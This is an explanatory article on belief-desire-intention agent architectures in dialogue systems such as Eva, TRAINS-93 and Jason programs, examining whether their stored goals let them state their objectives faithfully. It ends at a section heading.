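# Belief-desire-intention models in dialogue systems, and whether they let an AI state its objectives

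## Beliefs, desires and intentions as parts of a program

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that keeps separate records of its beliefs (what it takes to be true), desires (what it might try to bring about) and intentions (what it has committed to doing), and uses them to select its actions. The design dates from the 1980s. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, list air-traffic management, fault diagnosis on the space shuttle and the management of telecommunications networks among early uses of the design. Researchers have also used it in dialogue systems, programs that converse with a person, usually to complete a task. When a user asks what such a program is trying to do, it seems to have an unusual advantage because it can look up the answer. The quality of the answer depends on what the records contain and how they connect to the program's behaviour.

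Belief, desire and intention are everyday words about minds, but in a program each names a piece of data. A belief is a stored record of what the agent takes to be true, and it may be wrong. A desire is a state of affairs that the agent might try to bring about, and an agent's desires can conflict. A goal is a desire that the agent has adopted and stores explicitly. An intention is a course of action that the agent has committed to and keeps until the action is done, impossible or pointless. Objective is a broader term for anything a system's behaviour aims at, whether or not the system stores a record of it. In *Eva*, a paper on a BDI dialogue system, Cohen and Galescu (2023) claim that their system behaves as though it had intentions, but they leave open whether it has any.

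### Intention as a commitment

A program with only beliefs and desires could still act. Following classical decision theory, it would use its beliefs to estimate how well each available action is likely to serve its desires, then choose the best. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in a 1987 book that intentions have a distinct role in practical reasoning that no combination of beliefs and desires can fill. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) extended this argument to machines in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. Their premise is that calculation takes time, and while an agent weighs its options, the world may change enough to invalidate the assumptions behind the calculation. The longer the agent deliberates, the greater this risk becomes.

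Their remedy is commitment. Suppose a woman has decided to read a certain book today. The decision gives her a specific problem to solve, such as whether to get the book from a library or a bookshop. It also removes options. If she decides to pay for the book in cash, she can rule out a lunch that would use up all her cash without weighing its merits. Bratman and colleagues call the component that does this the compatibility filter, and it is useful only if checking an option for conflict takes less computation than deliberating about it. She can also plan her evening on the assumption that she will have the book. Merely wanting the book would do none of this, because she could want both the book and the lunch all day without deciding on either.

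An agent that never reconsidered its plans would do badly, because no agent can foresee everything. Bratman and colleagues therefore add an override, a set of circumstances serious enough to reopen a settled plan. The agent goes back to deliberating about everything if the override is too sensitive, and ignores important changes if it is not sensitive enough. In one of the situations they tabulate, the filter blocks an option and no override fires, but deliberation would have changed the plan. A system that reports its intentions may then report them accurately even though its current beliefs and desires no longer favour that plan.

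Belief-desire-intention models distinguish the plans that an agent has adopted from the recipes that it merely knows, which make up its plan library. If the plan library contains a recipe for making coffee, that is no evidence that the agent intends to make coffee.

### The persistent goal

In 1990 Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, put the idea of commitment into logic. They started from goals, which they understood as choices and therefore required to be consistent, as desires need not be. A bare choice may last only a moment, so they defined a stronger kind, the persistent goal, by stating when an agent may give it up. The formula below shortens the notation of Cohen and Galescu: GOAL marks what an agent X has chosen, and BEL marks what X believes. X has a persistent goal that P, relative to a condition Q, when

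PGOAL(X, P, Q) = GOAL ◊P ∧ ¬BEL P ∧ BEFORE( BEL P ∨ BEL □¬P ∨ ¬BEL Q, ¬GOAL ◊P )

The diamond means "eventually", the box means "always", and BEFORE(A, B) means that if B ever comes true, A comes true first. The first two parts of the formula mean that X has chosen that P will eventually hold and does not believe that P holds already. The third means that X will not give up this choice until it believes that P has come about, believes that P never can, or no longer believes Q. The condition Q usually records the reason for the goal. A program trying to book a clinic appointment because a user wants one may stop when it has made the booking, when it learns that the clinic has closed for good, or when the user changes her mind.

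*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) restates a simpler version without Q, which has only the conditions of success and impossibility. The versions with Q also differ from each other. The 1990 theory required the agent to believe that Q was false before it could drop the goal, whereas Cohen and Galescu require only that it no longer believe Q. Their booking program could therefore drop the appointment if it became unsure whether the user still wanted it.

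All the conditions depend on what the agent believes. If a program wrongly believes it has made the booking, it will drop that goal, so an accurate list of its goals will omit the booking its user is still waiting for.

Intention follows in one step. To intend an action A is to have a persistent goal of having done A:

INTEND(X, A, Q) = PGOAL(X, DONE(X, A), Q)

Cohen and Galescu simplify here as well, leaving out the original definition's requirement that the agent believed, just before acting, that it was about to do A. That requirement keeps accidents from counting as fulfilled intentions. The theory also does not make an agent intend everything it foresees. *Cohen and Levesque*, a survey page of 1994, lists seven properties that the two researchers took from Bratman as requirements on any reasonable theory of intention. The last is that agents need not intend the expected side effects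 of what they intend. The booking program may expect, but not intend, that its booking will leave another patient without a place. A full list of an agent's intentions therefore leaves out some of what it knowingly brings about.

One of the faults that the logician Munindar Singh found in the theory in 1992 concerns repeated actions. An agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes the goal has not yet been achieved. An agent that has just rung a bell believes it has done so, and therefore cannot intend to ring it again. Creel and colleagues repair this by attaching an expected outcome to every intended action. Their lumberjack swings the axe a second time in the same way, but to make a deeper cut. Similarly, an alarm rung again a second later is meant to warn whoever is within earshot by then. An intention with an expected outcome also specifies what the action is for, which a bare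 intention to act does not.

Rao and Georgeff disagreed with defining intention in terms of other attitudes. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) sets out their formalism, in which intention has equal status with belief and desire and does not reduce to them. In line with this view, working programs have mostly kept a separate structure for intentions, though that does not settle how the concept should be analyzed.

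### The reasoning cycle

Rao and Georgeff came to intentions through engineering. A program that decides the landing order of arriving aircraft has to deal with constantly changing wind. Strict decision theory would have it recompute the whole sequence at each change, while an ordinary computer program would run to completion whatever happened. Rao and Georgeff's air-traffic system OASIS, then on trial at Sydney airport, stored the chosen landing order as an intention and kept to it until it believed that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could not meet its assigned time.

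They concede that a designer can specify a system in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions without giving it a data structure for each. They still recommend separate structures, partly because these are useful when the system must communicate with people or other programs. Engineers hoped from early on that such a system could give an account of itself.

The full logic is too slow to run, since a program that proved theorems before each action might never act in time. Rao and Georgeff describe what practical systems do instead, taking as their model the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), one of the first working BDI systems. It stores only simple facts about the present, and it relies on plans that programmers have written in advance. In 1996 Rao condensed this style of programming into a small language, AgentSpeak. Most people who use it today do so through Jason, an interpreter for an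 extended version of the language. A plan in AgentSpeak has a trigger, a context condition (what the agent must believe for the plan to be usable) and a body of steps. Two plans for a thirsty agent might look like this:

    +!quench_thirst : in_stock(soda)  <- !buy(soda);  drink(soda).
    +!quench_thirst : in_stock(water) <- !buy(water); drink(water).

The trigger comes before the colon, the context condition comes after it, and the body is to the right of the arrow. An exclamation mark indicates a goal.

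When the agent runs, it updates its beliefs from its sensors and incoming messages, including the beliefs that the shop has soda and does not have water. The goal of quenching thirst arrives as an event. The interpreter searches the plan library for plans with a matching trigger and finds both, then tests their context conditions, which only the soda plan passes. It commits to that plan by adding the plan's body to its current intentions. It then executes one step, which in this case creates the subgoal of buying soda, and a later pass through the cycle will need a plan for that subgoal. Then the interpreter perceives again. Because the agent takes one step at a time and chooses each plan as late as possible, it can respond to changes that the programmer did not schedule.

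*Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (Sardina and Padgham, 2007) uses this example to examine how plans fail. The agent goes to the shop for soda to quench its thirst, but the soda has run out and the shop has bottled water. An AgentSpeak agent may then abandon the whole intention, including the goal of quenching its thirst. Agents in two successor languages, CAN and CANPLAN, may instead wait indefinitely for a delivery of soda. Sardina and Padgham designed a further language in which the agent gives up on soda, keeps the goal of quenching its thirst and buys the water. If there is no usable alternative, the agent keeps its blocked plan and waits.

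They also sort agents by how firmly they hold their goals, and the classes correspond to the clauses of the formula above. A blindly committed agent drops a goal only when it believes it has achieved that goal. A single-minded agent also drops a goal it believes is impossible. An open-minded agent also drops a goal whose motivation has lapsed. Rao and Georgeff's basic cycle has steps for discarding what has succeeded and what has become impossible, but no separate step for goals whose motivation has lapsed.

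### Goal trees and speech acts

To buy water instead of giving up, the agent in the shop needs a record that buying soda was only a means to an end. A goal tree records which goals and actions serve which higher goals. Drinking and buying sit below quenching thirst, and walking to the shop sits below buying. Reading down the tree shows how the agent intends to reach a goal, and reading up shows its reason for a step. PRS keeps the same information as a stack of plans, each called by the one beneath it. In the logic of persistent goals, the condition Q can record which goal a subgoal serves. Cohen and Galescu often use it this way, making one persistent goal relative to another. Once the agent no longer has the higher goal, it can drop everything that depended on it.

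Utterances enter the tree as speech acts, which are actions such as informing, asking or requesting. The idea comes from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle. It is useful to programmers because an utterance can then have preconditions and intended effects like any other action. Its effects are changes in what somebody believes or wants. In Cohen and Galescu's scheme, for instance, a speaker who is to inform a hearer whether P must already believe P or believe its negation. To plan such acts, a system needs a user model, which is a record of what the user believes, wants and intends. The model may record that the user knows her own date of birth without recording the date, and this gives the system a reason to ask her.

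When a dialogue system treats utterances as actions, it can place them in its goal tree. In Eva, for example, a question about a user's age comes under the goal of finding out whether she is eligible for a vaccine.

### What stating an objective requires

When a system states an objective, information in its data structures has to reach a person and be understood. This report divides that process into four conditions to organize the subject. No author named so far proposes this division.

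1. The system stores the objective explicitly.
2. The stored record produces the behaviour.
3. The words match the record.
4. The conversation partner understands the words.

OASIS shows how a correctly built system can fail the first condition. Each aircraft agent had a desired time of arrival, which it could in principle have met in many ways, such as by flying low at full speed. Rao and Georgeff mention that the programmers wrote plans only for the most fuel-efficient trajectories. Saving fuel was therefore an objective of the system in the wide sense, and it shaped every path the system chose, but it was not one of the agent's goals. If a controller had been able to ask the agent for its goals, a truthful reply would have included only the time of arrival. The condition is even harder to establish for language models, whose objectives come from a prompt or from training.

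The second condition is easy to take for granted because a stored goal's name looks like a description. In AgentSpeak, `quench_thirst` is a label that selects a plan. If a careless programmer had written a plan body that buys a newspaper, the agent would buy the newspaper while its records still showed the goal of quenching thirst. Sardina and Padgham trace this to two views of what a goal is. Theorists of agency treat a goal as a state of the world to reach, whereas most agent languages treat it as a task to carry out, and a program can complete the task without reaching the state. Sardina and Padgham's own language partly addresses this with a construct that holds a success condition, a program and a failure condition. If the program ends and the success condition is still false, the agent tries again. The stored state then has some influence on what the agent does, although retrying does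 not fix a poor plan.

Whether a system's words match its record depends partly on how it is built. Cohen and Galescu generate sentences from the same kind of logical formulas their system reasons with. They use language models to paraphrase these sentences, but not to generate them independently, because a language model is not sensitive to what the system is trying to convey and may produce something untrue. A statement of a goal or reason is faithful when it matches what produced the behaviour, so faithfulness requires both the second and third conditions. A sentence that copies the record exactly can still mislead if the record played no part in producing the behaviour.

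The fourth condition is that the listener must be able to understand the stated objective. A system that displayed the formula for its persistent goal on a patient's phone would meet the other three conditions, but the patient would not learn what the goal was.

A statement that meets all four may describe the system's own goal or a user's goal that the system has adopted, and users have no particular reason to distinguish them. In an example that Sardina and Padgham borrow from Rao, a cleaning robot adopts the goal of a clean room, without being asked, whenever it believes that the room is dirty and that it has nothing else to do. Cohen and Galescu's system, by contrast, adopts its user's goals unless they conflict with its other goals and obligations. When the user agrees to an appointment, the system forms a persistent goal of making one, relative to her wanting it, so the record shows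 whose goal came first. A system that reports an adopted goal is also making a claim about the user, and the accuracy of that claim depends on its user model.

The third thing is the system's purpose, the reason its designer or operator had for building and running it. A clinic might install a booking assistant to spend less on receptionists. The assistant can make appointments for years without that reason being recorded in its beliefs, plans or goal tree. If it can answer "what are you for?", someone at the clinic probably wrote the answer.

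## Planning utterances from goals

The simplest way to build a dialogue system is to script a reply to each thing the designer expects users to say. A plan-based system instead works from descriptions of actions and works out which of them would achieve its goals. It treats speaking as one more kind of action, so it asks a question for the same sort of reason that it books an appointment. Because each utterance comes from a plan, the system has a record of what the utterance was for. The systems that researchers have built on this idea since the late 1970s vary a good deal in how much that record contains.

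### Speech acts as steps in a plan

The method comes from AI planning, which Mannekote (2023) describes in *Towards a Neural Era in Dialogue Management for Collaboration* as a search for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the program can use it, and effects on the state of the world. For example, a robot must have the key to unlock a door, and afterwards it can open the door. In the 1970s Philip Cohen, Raymond Perrault and James Allen, then at the University of Toronto, began to describe speech acts in the same format.

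Cohen and Perrault's 1979 paper dealt with how a speaker gets from a goal to an utterance. Traum's *Conversational Agency* reproduces their plan for a request, which works backwards from the goal. Every step between the goal and the utterance is a belief or a want, either the speaker's or the hearer's. Suppose Sue wants John to shut a window. He will shut it if he can and wants to, so Sue has to get him to want to. Cohen and Perrault assume that John is cooperative, and will therefore want to shut the window once he believes that Sue wants him to. A request produces that belief, so Sue asks him.

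Allen's version of 1983 separates the request from its wording. In slightly simplified form it reads:

    REQUEST(speaker, hearer, act)
      body:    speaker and hearer mutually believe that
               the speaker wants the hearer to do the act
      effect:  the hearer wants to do the act

Anything that brings about the body counts as a request. "Please make orange juice" does so, and "We need to make orange juice" can too, even though it is grammatically a statement. A hearer therefore cannot determine the speaker's goal from the form of the sentence and has to infer it.

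In 1980, Allen and Perrault took up the problem of inferring a speaker's goal from an utterance, now known as plan recognition. It runs the planner's reasoning in reverse, from the observed utterance to its effect, then to an action that the effect would make possible, and so on until it reaches a goal that explains the utterance. Cohen's *Back to the Future for Dialogue Research* (2018) gives the example of a user who asks where the film *Dunkirk* is playing. People usually ask where something is because they want to go there, and they go to a cinema to watch a film, for which they need a ticket. If the showing has sold out, the name of the cinema is a correct answer, but the user's plan will still fail. A cooperative system adds that there are no tickets left, and perhaps offers to buy some for another cinema. Cohen calls this debugging the user's plan.

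Traum objects that the theory leans too heavily on cooperation. If John has no wish to please Sue, believing that she wants the window shut does not lead him to want to shut it, and nothing in the theory then leads him to reply. Yet people generally do reply, if only to refuse. The theory also fails to distinguish doing what someone has asked for from helping her after happening to learn what she wants. Traum and Allen's remedy was to have a request directly create an obligation to accept or reject it. A question likewise creates an obligation to answer. Obligations differ from goals, since an agent can be obliged to do something contrary to its goals. When a user asks a system built this way why it told them something, the accurate answer will sometimes be that they asked.

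### What the earlier systems stored

Traum wrote the dialogue manager for TRAINS-93, one of a series of systems from Allen's group at the University of Rochester in which a program and a user planned rail freight together. The manager stored its private beliefs, its beliefs about the user's beliefs, and the beliefs both parties shared. It stored proposals separately, because a speaker may be insincere or may suggest a course of action that nobody has yet agreed to. It also stored obligations, the speech acts it intended to perform, and a short script of goals for the whole conversation, which were to identify what the user wanted done, develop a shared plan for it, and carry out the plan.

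The manager followed a fixed order, considering its obligations first and its high-level goals last. In one of Traum's examples, the user mentions that there are oranges at Corning and asks whether there is a boxcar there. The system takes the remark about oranges as both information and a suggestion to use them in the plan. The question creates an obligation, so the system handles it first. It checks its beliefs, finds no boxcar at Corning, and answers "No there isn't", without reasoning about why the user wants to know. Traum considers this directness an advantage, but concedes that the order is too strict, since some goals should come before some obligations.

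Traum and a colleague had found that over half of the changes of speaker in a collection of task-oriented conversations began with a simple acknowledgement such as "ok". TRAINS-93 therefore moved the content of an utterance into the shared beliefs only after the other party had acknowledged it. Similarly, a system that states its goal and gets no response has little ground for recording that the user knows the goal.

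COGENT, published in 2018, developed out of TRIPS, the successor to TRAINS. One component handles collaboration in general and tracks the joint intentions of system and user, while another, supplied by the developer, handles planning and acting in the domain. This division is meant to let people without linguistic training build such systems. According to Cohen and Galescu, it also leaves COGENT without a deep model of the user's beliefs, so COGENT depends on the domain component for one. They say it can justify its answers but could not respond to "why do you ask?", although they believe that developers could extend it to do so. Galescu was also the lead author of the COGENT paper, which makes the criticism more credible. COGENT probably cannot explain its questions because their purpose lies in the domain plan, which the domain component handles.

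ARTIMIS came closer to the theory of intention. According to Cohen and Galescu, it was the first system to use a variant of Cohen and Levesque's logic. It was deployed to the public on Audiotel, a French telephone network, where callers spoke to it to find the services they wanted. It reasoned about beliefs and intentions despite many speech recognition errors. It made less use than Eva does of the links between goals and their subgoals, which a system needs to give reasons.

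### Eva's loop

Eva needs a description of every action that it or its user might plan. For vaccination, Cohen and Galescu's description comes to roughly this:

    Center vaccinates Patient
      precondition:             Patient has an appointment and is at the center
      applicability condition:  Center has vaccine and Patient is eligible
      effect:                   Patient has the vaccination

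The agent can act to satisfy a missing precondition, for example by making an appointment, but it cannot change an applicability condition. Whether a condition is one or the other depends on who is planning. A patient cannot remedy a shortage of vaccine, but a vaccination centre can order more, so vaccine supply is an applicability condition for the patient and a precondition for the centre.

The effect in such a description is only the intended one, so Eva does not infer from the action alone that the effect has occurred. When a user tells Eva something, it infers that she wanted it to believe what she said, and whether it then believes her depends on trust.

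Eva begins each pass through its main loop by observing what the user has done or said and recording that the user wanted the intended effect. It then applies its recognition rules until they yield nothing new, and attributes the resulting plan to the user. It checks this plan for obstacles, especially applicability conditions that it believes to be false. If it finds one, it looks for another way to achieve the user's higher goal, and if there is none, it tells the user about the problem.

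Eva then adopts the user's goals by the following rule, in which "sys" is Eva itself:

    pgoal(user, P, Q) and no provable pgoal(sys, ¬P, R)
        =>  pgoal(sys, P, pgoal(user, P, Q))

Eva adopts P as a goal unless it finds that it already has a persistent goal that P be false. The formula's last argument contains the user's goal, so Eva can drop P when it learns that she no longer wants it. Cohen and Galescu give the example of a user who wants to know the secret recipe for Coca-Cola. Eva will try to help her find out unless it has a goal that she not know.

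To plan for an adopted goal, Eva looks for an action whose effect matches the goal and forms an intention to perform it or get it done. Any precondition it believes is false becomes a new goal. If it does not know whether a condition holds, it forms a goal of finding out, which usually leads it to ask someone it believes has the answer. If the unknown condition is an applicability condition, Eva also blocks the intention and stops planning on that branch until it gets the answer. If Eva could perform an action that would benefit the user, it asks whether she wants it done.

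Eva next carries out some of the acts it intends and removes the intentions it has completed. If an act proves impossible, it removes that intention and everything that depended on it. For example, if a card company refuses a payment because the card is over its limit, Eva drops the intention to charge that card and tells the user why. It still has the goal of completing the purchase, so it plans again and may ask for another card. Eva then repeats the cycle.

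Several utterances are often ready at once, and Eva chooses among them by a ranking that its designers wrote. Confirmations and remarks that build rapport come early, and new questions to the user come last, one at a time. The ranking is not part of the goal tree, so the tree can supply the reason for asking a question but not the reason for asking it at that moment.

### From a nearby centre to the user's age

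Cohen and Galescu's main example starts with a user who asks, "Are there any covid vaccination centers nearby?" Taken literally, this is a yes-or-no question, but Eva applies three rules to infer what else the user wants. If someone wants to know whether a thing exists, Eva infers that they want to know which thing it is. If they want to know where a place is, Eva infers that they want to go there. If they want to be somewhere, Eva infers that they want to do what people normally do there, which at a vaccination centre is getting vaccinated. Eva therefore attributes to the user a goal that the user has not mentioned.

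Eva tells the user that CVS, a pharmacy six miles away, is a vaccination centre, and gives her the route. The name serves her goal of knowing which centres are nearby, and the route serves her inferred goal of going there, since she has to be at the centre to be vaccinated. In TRAINS-93 an obligation would have produced the reply, whereas Eva replies because it has adopted the user's goals.

Every inference of this kind is a guess, and Eva lowers the probability of an attributed goal with each rule it applies. In the example, a probability below 0.6 gives Eva its own goal of finding out whether the user has the attributed goal. It therefore asks whether she would like to be vaccinated at a covid vaccination center. When she says yes, Eva searches back through the conversation for the latest question that "yes" could answer, and concludes that she has confirmed the goal.

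Eva next asks the pharmacy, CVS, "Do you have covid vaccine available?" Eva's goal is to find out whether the user's plan can succeed there, which requires CVS to have vaccine. Eva does not know whether CVS has any, but believes that CVS knows. Eva did not ask earlier because it did not yet know that the user wanted a vaccination. CVS answers that it has vaccine, and Eva believes this because it trusts CVS on the matter.

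The user must also be eligible, and Eva has no record of whether she is. Its rules define eligibility by age and other facts, such as whether a person is an essential worker or cares for someone with a disability. Eva's goal of knowing whether she is eligible leads it to form goals of knowing whether she meets the conditions in these rules, and for that it needs her age. Its user model includes the assumption that she knows her age, so Eva asks, "How old are you?"

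The part of the goal tree that matters here looks like this, with the resulting utterances on the right:

    the user has the vaccination                (her goal, which Eva adopts)
      a center vaccinates the user
        the user is at the center               directions to CVS
        know whether the center has vaccine     question to CVS
        know whether the user is eligible
          know the user's age                   "How old are you?"

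Four goals and intentions stand above the age question in the tree, including the goal of knowing the user's age. Any of them would be a true answer if the user asked why Eva wanted to know, but they would not be equally helpful. The user can tell from the question that Eva wants to know her age, and she has just confirmed that she wants a vaccination. Eva gives the lowest goal whose content the user does not already believe, which here is to establish her eligibility. Eva cannot explain why age should affect eligibility, because the tree contains no reason for the eligibility rule.

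The same words could have come from a different goal. A bank that asks a caller for her date of birth may well have it on file and only want to check that she can supply it. Eva has a separate speech act for these verification questions. Their intended effect is that the speaker knows what the listener believes the answer to be, whereas an ordinary question is meant to give the speaker the answer itself. A user cannot tell the two apart by listening, but Eva's record distinguishes them.

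### The contrast with slot-filling

Most task-oriented systems of the 2010s worked by filling slots, a method that goes back to the 1977 program GUS. A slot is a piece of information that an action requires, such as the date, time or number of people for a restaurant booking. If a slot is empty, the system asks the user to fill it. Eva also asks for dates and times, and its questions look the same, but Mannekote describes form-filling assistants as having no goals of their own.

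In Eva the cause is a goal about the user's goals. With some details left out, the goal behind the question "What date would you like the appointment?" is

    pgoal(sys, ∃Day bel(sys, pgoal(user, the system makes an appointment for Day)))

Eva's goal is that there be some day that it believes the user wants for her appointment. The position of the "∃" (there is) matters because Eva can already believe that some day or other would suit her, but it needs to identify a particular day.

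This helps when the user does not simply supply a value. If she says "after 10 am", Eva places the restriction inside her goal, because it has learned that she wants a time after ten, not merely that the appointment will be after ten. If she says that she doesn't know, Eva records this and does not ask her again, because the question has the precondition that the listener knows the answer. If she says "ask Mary", Eva may plan a question to Mary.

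Cohen's restaurant example shows how much ordinary conversation doesn't fit the pattern of a question answered with a value. The system asks what time the user would like to eat, and the user asks for the earliest time available. The system offers 6 pm, which she rejects as too early, then suggests 7 pm, which she accepts. She never names a time herself. A plan-based system handles this without difficulty because its goal is to know when she wants to eat, and it can reach that goal through any exchange that reveals the answer. Cohen attributes the difficulty for slot-filling systems to more than language understanding. He notes that by 2018 neural networks could already translate complicated requests into logical formulas, but slot-filling systems had no way to represent them.

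Some systems lie in between. In 2019 Christian Muise and colleagues presented a system in which the developer describes the possible actions and a planner works out in advance a tree of the courses the conversation could take. Describing the actions is more compact than writing out a script. But the system records what it knows with fixed labels such as `have_destination`, and Cohen and Galescu object that such a label cannot specify who knows something. It therefore cannot represent that the user knows the destination and the system does not, which is why the system asks her.

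Stored goals may add little to an ordinary restaurant booking. Most users know why a restaurant needs a date and a time, and a sentence the designer has written for each slot would satisfy the few who ask. Stored goals help more when a question is further from the user's own aim, as when the system asks for the user's age during a search for a pharmacy.

### Where the approach breaks down

Eva's methods for conducting a dialogue do not depend on the subject, but it can only plan with actions that somebody has described. For each new domain, developers must supply the actions with all their conditions and effects, rules such as those for eligibility, what people normally do in different places, assumptions about what users know, and a list of whom each action benefits. Mannekote finds that most approaches from before neural networks needed similar manual work. Cohen suggested in 2018 that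 crowdsourcing and text mining might supply the actions. In 2023, he and Galescu still listed a tool for entering them as the most important thing missing, and said they were agnostic about where the knowledge should come from.

The descriptions also limit which goals Eva can attribute to people. Suppose a nurse asks about nearby vaccination centres because she is looking for work. The rules from the example would lead Eva to attribute to her the goal of getting vaccinated. If the probability is low enough, Eva's question will reveal the mistake. Otherwise, Eva will adopt a goal that the nurse does not have and start planning for it. The condition that she must still want the vaccination gives no protection, because Eva believes that she does. If asked what it was doing, Eva would report its own goal accurately but would be wrong about the nurse's. Avoiding such mistakes therefore depends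 largely on the probabilities, and Cohen and Galescu acknowledge that obtaining reasonable ones would require a massive data collection effort.

It is less clear whether the reasoning is too slow for conversation. Many researchers have supposed that it is, and Rao and Georgeff's practical systems relied on ready-made plans partly for this reason. Cohen and Galescu offer Eva as a counterexample, a system that converses in real time using speech and an animated face. Their evidence is the running system, not measurements. They also simplified the logic to reach this speed. Eva reasons with Horn clauses, the restricted form of rule that the programming language Prolog can run, and it uses the label "impossible" for what the theory defines as never true at any future time. Cohen and Galescu believe that the reasoning is sound, given these approximations, but do not claim that it finds every conclusion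 that follows.

The planning is approximate too. Eva may plan separately for each part of a goal, although the steps for one part can undo another, and it does not prove that a finished plan will work. Its designers think this matters little in conversation, where the system takes one step and then waits to see what the user does. Eva's records show what it intended an utterance to achieve, but not whether the utterance will achieve it.

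The 2023 paper reports no trial with users. It presents worked dialogues and a video, calls competitive evaluation "premature", and offers Eva as an existence proof. The dialogues show that a running program can have a stored goal for each question it asks, but not how often Eva would correctly infer the goals of people who had never seen it before. ARTIMIS, which served telephone callers, is better evidence that systems of this kind can work with the public, though it had less of the plan structure that Eva uses to give its reasons.

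Work on Eva has continued since. Cohen, Galescu and Shvo (2024) released a revised version titled *An Explainable Collaborative Dialogue System using a Theory of Mind*. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs and wants to others. In December 2025 they published *A framework for building explainable collaborative multimodal dialogue systems using a theory of mind* in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Cohen, Galescu and Shvo, 2025).

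## Selecting utterances from a library of plans

Eva works out what to say by reasoning from descriptions of actions. A designer can avoid most of this reasoning by writing an agent's plans in advance, in AgentSpeak or a similar language, along with any sentences the agent will say. The agent then only chooses which plan to use. It still stores goals, but some of what the designer wanted is expressed only in the conditions and steps of the plans, not in any goal the agent stores.

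In an extreme case the agent has no goals at all. The model answers to the exercises for Jason, the AgentSpeak interpreter, include this program for a vacuum-cleaning robot:

    +dirty  <- suck.
    +pos(1) <- right.
    +pos(2) <- down.
    +pos(3) <- up.
    +pos(4) <- left.

A plus sign without an exclamation mark means that a new belief triggers the plan. When the robot comes to believe that its location is dirty, it sucks up the dirt, and its position determines where it moves next. An observer would say it was trying to clean the floor, but a truthful list of its goals would be empty. The program also works poorly because it can leave dirt behind, and the model answers then give more goal-oriented versions.

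### The domestic robot

The best-known Jason program is a robot that brings its owner beer. Jason's *Examples and Exercises* lists it under five chapters of the Jason textbook. The book's description, which yan-elena, in *Domestic robot example*, reproduces, gives the robot the goal of serving beer to its owner. It must also look after the stock, ordering more from a supermarket when necessary, and obey "some rules hard-wired into the robot by the Department of Health", which limit how much beer the owner may drink in a day. An exercise sheet from the University of Freiburg mentions that the robot has three plans for the goal `has(owner,beer)`. The following sketch fits these descriptions, though it is not the book's own code:

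    // fetch
    +!has(owner,beer) : in_fridge(beer) & not over_limit(owner)
      <- !at(robot,fridge); take(beer); !at(robot,owner); hand_over(beer).

    // order
    +!has(owner,beer) : not in_fridge(beer)
      <- order(beer).

    // refuse
    +!has(owner,beer) : over_limit(owner)
      <- say("Health rules do not allow you another beer today. Sorry.").

All the plans have the same trigger, the new goal `has(owner,beer)`, which the robot acquires when its owner asks for a beer. The fetch plan is usable if the robot believes that there is beer in the fridge and does not believe that the owner is over the limit. Its body starts with the subgoal of being at the fridge, which needs its own plan. The robot then takes a bottle, acquires the subgoal of being beside the owner, and hands the bottle over. The order plan is for when the fridge is empty, and the refuse plan is for when the owner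 is over the limit. A separate rule, which the sketch leaves out, would count the day's beers to decide whether `over_limit(owner)` is true.

If the fridge is empty and the owner is over the limit, the order plan and the refuse plan are both usable. A selection function, which the designer can adapt to the agent, then chooses one. The robot may therefore order beer it is not allowed to serve, and its list of goals will not show why it did this instead of apologizing.

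Suppose that the fridge is full and the owner, who has reached the limit, asks for another beer. Only the refuse plan is usable. When the robot apologizes, its only listed goal is that the owner has a beer. The limit appears only in context conditions, which are not goals. The designer's concern for the owner's health has shaped what the robot does without becoming one of its goals, as fuel economy did in OASIS.

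The robot does mention health, because the programmer wrote the sentence. Part of the sentence matches the robot's records, since a rule against further beer did block the fetch plan. The rest gives the Department of Health's reason for the rule, and the robot has not stored that reason anywhere else. If someone kept the limit but changed its purpose to saving money, the robot would go on citing health until someone edited the text. A more careful programmer could have the robot fill in the permitted number of beers from its beliefs, so that the number stayed correct when the limit changed, but the word "health" would still be fixed. *Let Me Talk to You!*, by Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, describes ChatBDI, a framework that instead uses language models to generate the messages of Jason agents.

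The robot also needs a written plan to report failure. In the Freiburg exercise, if one of the plans for `has(owner,beer)` fails, or none is usable, the owner is left waiting for the beer forever. Students have to add a plan that tells the owner that the robot cannot achieve the goal. Without this plan, the interpreter still detects the failure, but the robot does not report it.

### A toy that can change the subject

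Fixed sentences become tiresome in a long conversation, especially one meant to be fun. Wong, Cavedon and colleagues (2012), in *Goal-Driven Approach To Open-Ended Dialogue Management using BDI Agents*, describe a conversational toy that chats with children and offers cooking games, stories and quizzes. They wanted its conversation to be varied but coherent, so they kept the wording out of the plans. The plans guide an activity, and a separate component, the Conversation Manager, picks sentences from a library of fragments.

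The cooking game is a tree of goals and plans. A goal can have several plans and a plan several subgoals, but the toy needs to complete only one plan per goal, along with all of that plan's subgoals. A fairly small number of plans can therefore produce many different games. For the first subgoal, `DoIntro`, the Conversation Manager finds an introduction suited to cooking. The toy then selects a plan for settling what the child will make. This plan sets the number of exchanges, supplies key phrases to help find suitable sentences, and creates an `Interact` goal for each exchange. The Conversation Manager chooses a sentence, analyses the child's answer, and returns key phrases and a response category to the plan. The toy uses these to form a belief about what food they are preparing, then moves on to the subgoal `CookProcess`.

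In the published example, the user mentions chocolate and then ice cream on toast, and the toy proposes making ice cream because that activity is related to the conversation. Partway through the cooking game, the user asks for a story. The toy suspends the game, tells the story, and then returns to its question about the recipe. It can do this because it keeps unfinished activities on a stack.

The toy therefore stores enough to report that it is playing a cooking game and which stage it has reached. Reporting why it says a particular sentence is much harder. A question about the recipe and a question about a saucepan both serve the goal `Interact`, and the Conversation Manager chooses between them by matching key phrases. Where the designers supplied two plans for variety, the tree also contains no reason for using one over the other. The purpose of the whole toy is to keep the child entertained,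 but the cooking tree does not include that goal.

Nine people each typed to the toy for ten minutes, and it produced 229 utterances in all. They rated each response from 0 (very odd) to 4 (very sensible), and most ratings tended towards 3. Seven of the nine found the variation reasonable, but four called the conversation as a whole scattered. Wong and colleagues consider this promising given the toy's limited knowledge. The trial was small, and its questions concerned the quality of the conversation. No one asked the participants whether they could tell what the toy's goals were, or asked the toy to state them.

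### Arguing about hospital beds

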